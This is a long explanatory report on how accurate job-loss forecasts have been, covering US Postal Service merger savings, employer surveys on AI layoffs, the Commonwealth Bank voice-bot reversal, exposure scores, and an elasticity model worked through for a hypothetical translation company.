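In January 2015 the US Postal Service stopped promising overnight delivery for ordinary first-class letters. Plants could then spread sorting over more of the day and use fewer machines. Managers forecast savings of $805 million a year. Auditors could confirm only 5.6 per cent of the savings forecast for 2016 and 2017, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Operational Window Change Savings* (2018).

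The true saving could be higher than the confirmed figure because the Postal Service hadn't set up a way to track it each year. It also couldn't show how it had calculated the $805 million, which it had split off from a larger forecast. Auditors also confirmed $233 million in avoided costs, mostly from machines that it no longer had to upgrade, but the original forecast didn't include these.

Managers expected to save $11.5 million a year by moving mail to more efficient machines, and saved $10.7 million in the first year and $11 million in the second. But 84 per cent of the forecast savings depended on matching staff hours more closely to the work throughout the day. For 2016, managers claimed about $200 million of the $679 million they had forecast from this, and they gave no figure for 2017. Auditors couldn't confirm any of the claimed savings, and found that productivity had fallen by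 14 per cent since the change.

The managers knew how fast the machines ran but misjudged how quickly plants would reorganise people's work, especially as letters declined and packages increased. They hadn't tested how the savings would change if the mix of mail changed. The problem went beyond one project. Between 2014 and 2018, sorting hours rose by 0.01 per cent, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General, while mail volume fell by 9 per cent, according to FEDweek.

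Old data caused other errors. By April 2014, 90 of the 94 studies for a planned round of mergers relied on data more than three years old. When auditors used newer figures for 45 mergers that hadn't started, the forecast savings fell 19 per cent, from $311.8 million to $253.1 million, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Area Mail Processing Consolidations* (2015). The Postal Service disputed that calculation. It also rejected a proposed time limit between a study and its merger, arguing that it needed flexibility.

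### Small errors in hours, large errors in cuts

Each year the Postal Service also plans the total hours that its sorting plants will use. From 2022 to 2024 it planned 578 million hours, and the plants used only about 2 per cent more. The plan was meant to cut 28.1 million hours, but the plants cut 17.3 million, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Efforts to Reduce Workhours in Mail Processing* (2025). The small error in the total therefore made the planned reduction wrong by 38 per cent. A job-impact assessment forecasts the reduction, so it is much harder to get right than an ordinary staffing budget.

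In 2022 managers planned to cut 7.9 million hours, but hours rose. In 2023 hours fell by 3.9 million more than planned. Few planners could have foreseen some of the causes of these gaps, such as a government programme to post Covid tests to homes or the collapse of a contractor whose work the plants had to take over. Other causes were internal, including trouble at newly reorganised plants in Atlanta and Houston.

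Hours are also a poor guide to the number of people affected. A cut of 17.3 million hours equals about 8,300 full-time jobs, but sorting staff fell by about 20,000 over the three years. About 87 per cent of that fall was among "pre-career" staff, who don't have permanent posts, and a forecast in hours would not have shown that they were most at risk. Some managers had also removed people who hadn't worked for a long time, so the fall overstates how many people lost work.

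### The right total for the wrong reasons

The forecast for the Richmond centre, which opened in Virginia in July 2023, is the most accurate in the table. Managers expected the centre to save the equivalent of about 115 full-time jobs in 2024, and it saved 5 per cent more. But the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Network Changes* (2025) breaks the hours down by type of work and location, and most of the forecasts at that level were far off.

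| Work | Forecast change in hours | Actual change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in Richmond | +184,828 | +51,878 |
| Sorting in Norfolk | −348,631 | −313,786 |
| Sorting in Rocky Mount | −41,975 | −19,894 |
| Maintenance in Richmond and Norfolk | −33,925 | +29,108 |
| **Total** | **−239,703** | **−252,694** |

The errors in the four parts add up to about 253,000 hours, as much as the total saving. They nearly cancelled out because Richmond needed far fewer extra sorting hours than managers had expected. The forecast would have made a maintenance worker fear for their job, but the maintenance department ended up needing more hours.

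Some of Richmond's saving may also reflect work that the plant did late or badly. Staff attendance was low, and the share of the region's first-class mail arriving on time fell from 91 per cent in the summer before the opening to 85 per cent two years later. Performance was poor in much of the country, so the new centre can't be the only cause of the decline.

Atlanta's new centre did worse. Its designers had underestimated the volume of mail and hadn't allowed for how long trailers took to unload, and some drivers waited up to 13 hours. The inspector general thought the centre was unlikely to achieve its expected savings in 2026 and 2027, according to Save the Post Office's *OIG report on Network Changes*.

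### Did the studies stop any job cuts?

The required studies filtered out some mergers. In 2005 a computer model identified 139 groups of plants that the Postal Service might combine, and managers began studies of 46. By 2007 they had approved two and rejected or shelved 33. GAO complained that the Postal Service had no fixed criteria for approval, so the reasons aren't clear. But a study that shows small savings gives managers a reason to stop.

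Opposition from unions and members of Congress also mattered. They pressed for delay in 2014, partly because they doubted the timing and justification of the next round of mergers, and the Postal Service deferred 68 mergers in May 2015. According to GAO, the Postal Service began 59 new reviews after July 2023 and paused the process in 2024. The studies and their public meetings gave opponents something to challenge, although the decline in service would probably have caused protests anyway.

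The Postal Service laid no one off in the 35 completed mergers that auditors examined. Staff moved to other sites, took early retirement or resigned. These rules eased the change for existing employees, as German works councils seem to do, but work hours still fell.

The Postal Service's handbook (USPS, 2023) still has a chapter on reviewing mergers afterwards, but the current reorganisation as a whole has no up-to-date forecast to review. In 2021 management expected it to save between $22 billion and $31 billion over ten years. Management now calls those figures outdated, hasn't replaced them and doesn't track savings by project, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of Postal Service's Network Changes* (2026). Sorting hours fell by 9 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but first-class mail fell by 17 per cent and packages by 10 per cent, so it is unclear how much of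 the saving came from the reorganisation. Management has agreed to set a five-year schedule and to measure savings in hours against a baseline, with a target date of June 2027.

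## How accurate have predictions of AI's job effects been?

The Postal Service could check its forecasts because it recorded the hours its plants used. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a handful of surveys in which employers report what they expect and, later, what happened. In these surveys, between two and twelve times as many firms expected job cuts as later reported them. Employers have been much better at predicting whether they would use AI at all. Ratings of how much of an occupation's work AI could do have given some indication of which workers would fare worse, but not of how many jobs would be lost. Most expert predictions can't be checked yet.

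### What employers expected and what they did

Each August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey whether AI led them to lay off, hire or retrain workers in the past six months. In 2024 and 2025 it also published what the businesses expected for the next six months. The consultancy McKinsey has asked companies a similar question about the year ahead. The table draws on the New York Fed's *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), and on McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). The New York figures are for service firms that used AI or planned to.

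| Response to AI | Firms expecting it | Firms reporting it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs, New York, 2024 to 2025 | 12% | 1% |
| Layoffs, New York, 2025 to 2026 | 13% | 4% |
| Less hiring, New York, 2025 to 2026 | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| More hiring, New York, 2024 to 2025 | 19% | 11% |
| More hiring, New York, 2025 to 2026 | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retraining, New York, 2024 to 2025 | 53% | Just over 33% |
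| Retraining, New York, 2025 to 2026 | Nearly 50% | Just over 33% |
| Smaller workforce, McKinsey, 2025 to 2026 | 32% | 14% |

Employers overestimated nearly every kind of change, including the welcome ones, so general pessimism about jobs doesn't explain the errors. The share of New York service firms that expected to lay off workers because of AI exceeded the share that reported doing so by 11 percentage points in the first year and 9 in the second. A forecast of no such layoffs would have been off by 1 point and 4 points. New York's manufacturers expected no such layoffs in either year and reported none.

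The New York comparison is flawed because its periods don't match. Firms surveyed in August 2025 predicted what they would do by February 2026, but the next survey covered February to August, so neither survey would have recorded a layoff in October. McKinsey's result is more convincing because its periods do match, although McKinsey sells advice on AI and probably had different respondents in the two years.

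The number of firms involved is also small. If 200 service firms had answered in 2024, when a quarter of them used AI, the 10 per cent of users that reported layoffs would have been five firms. Among all service firms, including those that didn't use AI, about 2.5 per cent reported AI layoffs in 2024, 0.4 per cent in 2025 and 2.4 per cent in 2026. With so few firms reporting layoffs, these figures don't establish a trend.

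Expectations have risen anyway. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 39 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. If they overestimate as much as the previous year's respondents did, about 17 per cent will report a reduction in 2027.

### How many jobs employers expect to lose

The share of firms expecting to cut jobs is a poor guide to how many jobs they expect to cut, because a firm that dismisses two people counts as much as one that dismisses 2,000. Economists who surveyed about 750 American chief financial officers therefore also estimated the size of the cuts. According to Fortune (2026), 44 per cent of the officers planned some AI-related cuts in 2026, but the planned cuts came to only 0.4 per cent of jobs, or about 502,000.

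Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put similar questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, working with central banks in three of those countries. More than 90 per cent said AI had not changed their staff numbers over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent on average, with larger falls in Britain (1.4 per cent) and the United States (1.2 per cent). The American figure is equivalent to 0.4 per cent a year, the same as the finance chiefs' estimate. The agreement is decent evidence of what employers think, but both surveys could be wrong in the same direction.

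The averages are also approximate. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted any fall of less than 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent and any larger fall as 7.5 per cent. A company that expected to halve its workforce would be counted as cutting 7.5 per cent, so the average would be too small if a few firms planned very deep cuts. The averages also leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet.

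Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by showing that executives' ordinary predictions of staff growth a year ahead closely matched what happened. But executives base those predictions on long experience of orders and staff turnover, and few of them have yet seen AI change their staff numbers. Their forecasts of AI's effect are also changing quickly. British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 per cent when first asked in early 2025, and by 1.4 per cent when asked again less than a year later. American employees, asked about their own firms, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

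Layoff figures alone can't show which predictions are right, because British firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. A firm of 1,000 people that expected the average British reduction would lose 14 jobs, and nine of those would not appear in a count of departures.

Researchers could check the finance chiefs' forecast early in 2027 by asking them how many jobs they cut. National statistics aren't suitable for this, because 502,000 jobs is only about 3 per cent of the layoffs and discharges that American private employers make each year. Challenger's count of announcements isn't suitable either, because it includes only the cuts that employers publicly blame on AI.

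### Firms predict their use of AI better than its effects

At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of American firms planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared such forecasts with later use from 2023 to 2026. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

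An error of 2 points is small now that about a fifth of firms use AI, but it was large in early 2024, when about 5 per cent did. Firms overestimated growth at first, then underestimated it. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent, according to the trade publication TechInformed. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so this close match is slightly weaker evidence that firms' predictions were accurate.

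In a 2019 survey, some early adopters of AI said they wanted to automate work that people were doing. Highfill and Samuels also compared industries' stated motives with their later output and use of labour, and often found no clear link. Because the comparison covers whole industries, some firms may have cut jobs as planned without visibly affecting their industry's figures. Still, a firm has much less control over what happens after it buys a tool than over whether it buys one.

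### The Commonwealth Bank and its voice bot

One employer's forecast publicly failed within weeks. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service workers because it had introduced an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union said this was the first time the bank had told it of job cuts because of AI.

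Union members working on the phones disagreed with the bank's account. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, they describe rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders having to answer calls. The union says it took a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to share its call figures.

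The bank reversed the decision days before a further hearing on 25 August. A spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

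The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts. If each call takes ten minutes, that is about 333 hours, or the working week of nine full-time employees. If staff spend only half their time on calls, it is 18 employees. To fill 45 jobs, the calls would have had to last about 50 minutes each, even if staff did nothing else. The bank may have counted other savings. Anyone with the call records could have checked the figure in an afternoon, but the union didn't have them.

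The bot may have done what the bank claimed. If it handled 2,000 calls while total calls rose by 3,000, the bank would have correctly forecast what the software could do but misjudged how many staff it would need.

This single case, which involved 45 of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre jobs (under 2 per cent), can't show how often such forecasts fail. A strong union and a tribunal exposed the error, while a company whose forecast proves right has little reason to announce it. Information Age also mentions that the payments firm Klarna and the technology company IBM rehired people after replacing staff with AI, but news coverage favours reversals.

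The reversal doesn't seem to have changed the bank's wider plans. The union counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank in 2026 up to late September, many of them in technology, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles.

### How researchers score an occupation's exposure

Employers forecast job effects for their own firm. Researchers forecasting for an occupation usually start with an exposure measure, a score of how far a technology could do the occupation's tasks.

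The best-known early prediction is *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read official task descriptions for 70 occupations and judged whether a computer could do the whole job. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on these judgements, using nine characteristics of each occupation, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent. Frey and Osborne thought these occupations could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

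Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was an estimate of the share of American jobs that would become technically possible to automate. They didn't predict how many jobs would be lost, though many people read the figure as a forecast of losses. Since 2013, American payrolls have grown by more than 20 million.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues took a finer approach in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), written mostly at OpenAI. Instead of judging whole jobs, people and the GPT-4 model judged each task separately. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. It counted as indirectly exposed if this would need extra software built around the model. Their main score for an occupation is:

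exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 is the share of tasks directly exposed and E2 the share indirectly exposed. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four directly exposed and four indirectly, scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. By this kind of measure, about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half.

A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the jobs will disappear. An employer whose staff can do the same work in half the time could cut staff or take on more work, and the score is the same in both cases.

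### Old scores against later employment

Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the fullest test of the older scores. They compared automation-risk scores, which OECD researchers had built partly from the judgements behind Frey and Osborne's study, with employment growth in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in all 21 countries. It grew by 18 per cent in low-risk occupations but only 6 per cent in high-risk ones.

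The scores identified the occupations that would do worse, but they would have been badly wrong as predictions of how many jobs would vanish. Even the ranking is only partial evidence that the scores predicted the effects of automation, since some of these occupations may have grown slowly for other reasons, such as trade or changes in what people buy.

Scores also become outdated as the technology changes. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave developers of application software about a 4 per cent probability of automation, among the lowest of the 702 occupations they scored. Eloundou and colleagues' method ranks software work near the top for exposure to AI. An employer relying on the 2013 list would have rated its programmers as low risk.

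Employers' forecasts don't match the newer scores well either. Language-model exposure is highest in fields such as finance, information and professional services. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, British executives in wholesale and retail expected AI to cut employment most, by 2 per cent, followed by hotels and restaurants at 1.8 per cent. This is partly because the survey counts robotics and older machine learning as AI. Executives in information and communications expected the largest gains in productivity, but their firms may not need fewer people if demand for their services grows.

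### What has happened to jobs so far

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare employment before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

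The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales. It can't fully rule out causes that affected junior staff in exposed occupations across firms, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software is an obvious possibility.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that by 2024 chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or employment, either for workers who used them or at workplaces that encouraged their use.

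The studies disagree partly because the Danish results stop at 2024, while the American payroll data run well into 2025. Their different methods probably explain more of the disagreement. The Danish study compares people and workplaces that took up chatbots with those that didn't. The American study compares young workers across occupations, which makes it easier to find an effect on people who never got hired. Strict employment law is an unlikely explanation, because Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily.

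A large effect on young workers can also be hard to see in national figures. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are 2 per cent of all employees, a 16 per cent fall in their number is 0.3 per cent of total employment, spread over about three years. Such a fall can therefore be consistent with what researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025, that the share of Americans working in highly exposed occupations had barely moved since ChatGPT's release and that exposure had no visible link to unemployment.

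The newest evidence, from 2026, still shows few layoffs. In the New York Fed's August survey, 15 per cent of service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, almost four times the share that had laid people off, and 13 per cent had hired more. The fact that more firms cut hiring than laid people off fits the payroll study, because young people depend most on new vacancies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a national survey between November 2025 and January 2026, found that only 2 per cent of firms had reduced employment because of AI.

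Limited use may explain much of why AI's effects on jobs have been small over the past three years. At the typical New York service firm that used AI, only 17 per cent of workers used it, and three-quarters of service firms described their investment as minimal to modest. The Census paper found more job cuts at firms that had built AI into more of their business functions and spent more on running it. Once the researchers accounted for both factors, workers' own use of AI for tasks like writing and searching had no significant link to job cuts. If more firms adopt AI as deeply as the heaviest users, these small effects will be a poor guide to the next three years.

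### What the experts predicted

Experts disagree so widely about AI's effects that some must be wrong. Yotzov and colleagues quote two estimates of how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a total gain of at most 0.66 per cent in the United States. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16 per cent over the decade. The two measures of productivity differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. Experts' views on productivity usually shape their views on jobs.

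Forecasts of jobs themselves are often too vague to score. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman Sachs acknowledges that an "AI-driven layoff wave" has not arrived, according to Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Its economists expect little hiring and little firing to continue for another year, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, also reports, and that forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. They also expect displacement to have a larger impact in later years, but Cameron gives no size or date for it, so almost any rise in job losses after 2027 would fit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI will halve entry-level jobs in some white-collar work, according to Fortune. His prediction includes a size, but its deadline is still years away.

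An expert can also correctly predict that a technology will improve but misjudge its effect on jobs. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. AI has become very good at this, but hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists.

Nobody seems to have published accuracy scores for a panel of experts who made short-range forecasts of AI's effect on jobs. Without such scores, there is no good reason to prefer a prominent economist's forecast to the average forecast of several thousand employers.

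### Choosing a predictor

Employer surveys are the best of these predictors for the whole economy, if the reader scales the answers down. They give a number and a date, and the people answering know their own plans. Scaling the 502,000 job cuts that finance chiefs expected by McKinsey's ratio of reported to expected cuts gives about 220,000 for 2026. This is a rough guess because the ratio counts firms, not jobs. It will also be too low if employers, having overestimated AI for years, are late to notice when it starts to remove jobs faster.

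At the level of occupations, recent exposure scores are more useful than employers' answers, because employers seldom break losses down by job. The scores rank occupations better than they predict the size of any loss, and the payroll study suggests looking at recruits before experienced staff. A school-leaver choosing a career could reasonably give the scores some weight, but a 50-year-old accountant has less reason to.

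National surveys and occupational scores are not much help in predicting job cuts at a single firm. Two insurers with the same mix of clerks will have the same exposure score, even if one has rebuilt its claims process around AI and the other has bought a few chatbot licences. The Census results suggest that the first is more likely to cut jobs. Only the employer knows how it is using AI before the decision is made, and it can still get the forecast wrong. The Commonwealth Bank had its own call figures but, by the union's account, didn't properly consider that the increase in calls would last for months.

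## What would an accurate forecast need to know?

The Commonwealth Bank's reversal suggests that an accurate forecast has to cover how customers, competitors and staff will respond, as well as what the technology can do. After automating the same 30 per cent of a job, one company may need a quarter fewer people while another hires.

### From automated work to jobs

Take a translation company with 1,000 translators, whose pay makes up half its costs. It installs an AI system that takes over 30 per cent of their work. The number of translators it then needs depends on four things:

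- the share of the work that AI takes over (a), here 0.3
- the occupation's share of the company's costs (c), here 0.5
- pass-through, the share of the saving that customers receive as lower prices
- the elasticity of demand (e), roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1 per cent

In the simplest case the AI is free and customers get the whole saving. Of every €100 that a translation used to cost, €50 paid for translators. The AI saves 30 per cent of that, or €15, so the price falls to €85, which is 1 − ac of the old price. Sales grow by a factor of (1 − ac)^(−e), while each translation takes only 1 − a as much of the translators' time. Multiplying the two gives the labour the company still needs, as a fraction of what it had:

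remaining labour = (1 − a)(1 − ac)^(−e)

| Elasticity (e) | Change in sales | Translators needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8% | 759 | −24% |
| 1 | +18% | 824 | −18% |
| 2 | +38% | 969 | −3% |
| 3 | +63% | 1,140 | +14% |

Employment is unchanged at an elasticity of about 2.2. An engineer could test the system, report correctly that it does 30 per cent of the work, and still not know whether the company will need 241 fewer translators or 140 more.

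The cost share matters because it limits how far the price can fall. If translators were a quarter of the company's costs, the same automation would cut the price by only 7.5 per cent, and the break-even elasticity would rise to 4.6. If they were 5 per cent of costs, the break-even elasticity would be about 24, which is implausible for almost any product. So when AI takes over part of a small support department's work, customers will rarely buy enough extra to keep all its staff busy.

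The formula assumes that wages and quality stay the same, that translators can fill their freed time with more of the remaining work, and that no rival changes its price. If AI does the whole job (a = 1), no labour is needed at any elasticity.

### Measuring the share of the work

Test results are a poor substitute for a record of how workers divide their time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of its own agents, which completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting several hours, and 25 per cent of complex programming tasks for running finished models. At those rates, agents would finish 68 per cent of the work of an engineer who spends four days a week on checks and one on that kind of programming, but 36 per cent for an engineer with the opposite week, though both might have the same job title.

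Neither figure is the share of labour saved, because somebody has to find and redo the failed work, and even successful output may need checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models this problem by separating the work of producing a first version from the work of judging it. In its example, a 10 per cent fall in human production work cuts total labour by 7.5 per cent in one occupation and 5.7 per cent in another, where judging takes up more of the job. If AI cut production work by 40 per cent, *a* would be 0.30 in the first occupation and 0.23 in the second.

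Experiments offer a rough check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts productivity gains at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies but 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. If those gains are extra output per hour, the workplace range implies an a of 0.13 to 0.23. An a of 0.3 requires a gain of 43 per cent, which is above the range for most workplace experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, an employer using the workplace results would forecast that the translation company needs 10 to 18 per cent fewer people, and one using the highest gain from the controlled studies would forecast 31 per cent fewer. Newer tools may do better than those tested, but a company's own pilot, with its own staff and documents, is still a better guide than a supplier's demonstration.

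### What the AI costs and who keeps the saving

AI isn't free, and a company can keep some of the saving. Adding both to the formula gives:

remaining labour = (1 − a)(1 − p·a·c·(1 − k))^(−e)

Here p is pass-through, the share of the saving that goes to customers, and k is the cost of the AI as a share of the wages it replaces. At an elasticity of 3, the translation company needs 1,140 people if the AI is free and customers get the whole saving. If the AI costs a fifth of the wages it replaces, the company needs 1,027. If the AI is free but the company keeps half the saving, it needs 884. With both changes it needs 843. The 14 per cent rise in jobs becomes a 16 per cent fall, even though the software can do exactly the same work.

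How much of the savings a company passes on to customers depends mostly on competition. A company with many rivals will have to cut its prices once they automate too, while one with a captive market can keep the savings. Its owners will spend or invest that money, which may create jobs, but not for these translators.

### How strongly customers respond

The elasticity is the number an employer is least likely to have, and it changes over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) estimates it for three American industries early in their growth and again much later.

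| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. In the twentieth century, better machines reduced employment. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition caused some of the later losses.

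Bessen explains the reversal by what people use a product for. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but only a modest one for curtains. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes new uses affordable. Once people have most of the cloth they want, further cuts increase sales very little. Bessen acknowledges that the estimates are very rough, but a fall from above 2 to almost nothing is too large to be measurement error.

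In Bessen's model, wages are the only cost (c = 1 in the formula above), so employment grows whenever the elasticity is above 1. The lower the occupation's share of costs, the higher the elasticity must be for employment to grow. The translation company needs an elasticity of 2.2, slightly more than even cotton's early 2.13.

Economists disagree about where today's occupations stand. On a panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site, nearly everyone expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years. When the panel named the occupations that would lose and gain the most jobs from AI within a year, software development appeared on both lists. No panellist put the same occupation on both, so the panellists disagreed about the direction. Cheaper programming will lead to many new projects if software is like cotton cloth in 1810, but companies will need fewer programmers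 if it is like cotton cloth in 1995.

Some newer measures include estimates of demand. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* rates more than 900 American occupations on exposure to AI, elasticity of demand, and how far the work needs a human. This should improve on exposure alone, but an occupation's rating is an average across very different employers. Demand might be much less elastic for a company that translates patents, which inventors must file whatever the price, than for one that translates online shop listings. The company's own record of how orders changed when it changed its prices is a better source, but even that is uncertain if AI allows a much deeper price cut than any the company has tried.

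### From lost posts to layoffs

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, so the translation company needs 759 people, and it has two years to reach that number. If 10 per cent of the staff leave each year and the company replaces none of them, 900 remain after one year and 810 after two. It then lays off 51. The other 190 posts disappear without anyone losing a job.

The 51 layoffs wouldn't require a federal notice in the United States, because they are only 6 per cent of the remaining staff and the WARN Act's threshold for a site that stays open is one-third. The public record wouldn't show that almost a quarter of the jobs had gone.

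The layoff figure is also much less stable than the number of posts. If 5 per cent of staff left each year instead of 10, the company would lay off about 143 people. If 13 per cent left, it would lay off nobody. Speed matters as much, because if the company wanted to reach 759 posts within three months, only about 26 people would have left by then and it would have to lay off 215.

Past turnover is only a rough guide to how many staff will leave. They may leave faster once they hear about the plan, or stay if other translation companies are also cutting back. The people who leave may be the ones the company needs, so it has to hire in one department while dismissing staff in another.

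*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation of a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs, gives some support to this arithmetic. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, with reduced hiring accounting for 60 per cent of the lost jobs and layoffs for the rest. At an elasticity of 2, however, layoffs accounted for the larger share. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by less than one point. AI did about a third of the work in every case, much as it does at the translation company. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and it doesn't establish which elasticity is realistic.

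### Jobs outside the assessed firm

An assessment covers one employer, but some of the job losses may occur at other firms. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. The 598 that bought industrial robots were large and employed about 20 per cent of the workforce.

Employment grew by 10.9 per cent more at the firms that bought robots than at similar firms that didn't, but it fell at the robot buyers' competitors. The researchers measured this fall by comparing firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products, and so competed with robot buyers to different degrees. When robot-buying competitors' market share was 10 percentage points higher, a firm's employment fell by 2.5 per cent.

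Across a whole industry, the average level of robot adoption was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment. Firms' own robots raised employment by 0.7 per cent, while competitors' robots reduced it by 3.9 per cent. Growing firms may be more likely to buy robots, which would exaggerate the gain. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger firms more weight and allowed for competition, the difference in employment at firms with robots shrank to 3.5 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

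In the translation example, the company's own elasticity might be 3, because customers switch to whichever company is cheapest, even if people buy hardly any more translations in total. It would then add 140 jobs while selling 63 per cent more. If all those sales came from rivals with the old technology, the rivals would need 628 fewer people, and the industry would lose 488 jobs even though the company that automated had truthfully forecast growth. Nobody would tick the box for automation, because the rivals would truthfully tell New York's labour department that they were dismissing people because of falling sales.

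Outsourcing can also hide losses. Suppose the translation company uses 500 freelancers as well, and needs 24 per cent less labour in total. It could stop using 361 freelancers, keep all 1,000 employees, and report no job losses. The freelancers might not count as anyone's employees, so the figures would not include their lost work.

Some effects outside the firm are good for jobs. Customers who pay less for translations might sell in more countries and hire people to do it. The French figures leave out such gains in other industries, which could be large or small. Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs in Germany made up for the factory jobs that robots removed. But in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of the local population by 0.2 percentage points, according to the research review in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026).

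New kinds of work are even harder to forecast. The same review cites research on census records which found that most Americans now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Nobody could have listed those jobs in an assessment at the time. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that studies of AI have the same limitation, since they cover the occupations that exist today. Bessen notes that past predictions of technological unemployment consistently missed major new sources of demand. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast of national job losses, but a displaced translator may not benefit from the new jobs, which may be in another city and need different skills.

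### Forecasts that go out of date

An assessment describes the AI that existed when somebody tested it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Canadian employers must give 120 days' notice of a technological change, which is long enough for one doubling. The 18 months that Allianz Partners gave for its restructuring would allow five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

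A company that tests a system in January and deploys it in December might therefore be deploying a much more capable system than the one it tested. If the share of work the system can take over has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, the translation company will need 577 people instead of 759 at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 3, it will need 1,185 instead of 1,140. Better AI enlarges whichever effect the market was already producing, whether job losses or gains, so an outdated forecast can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

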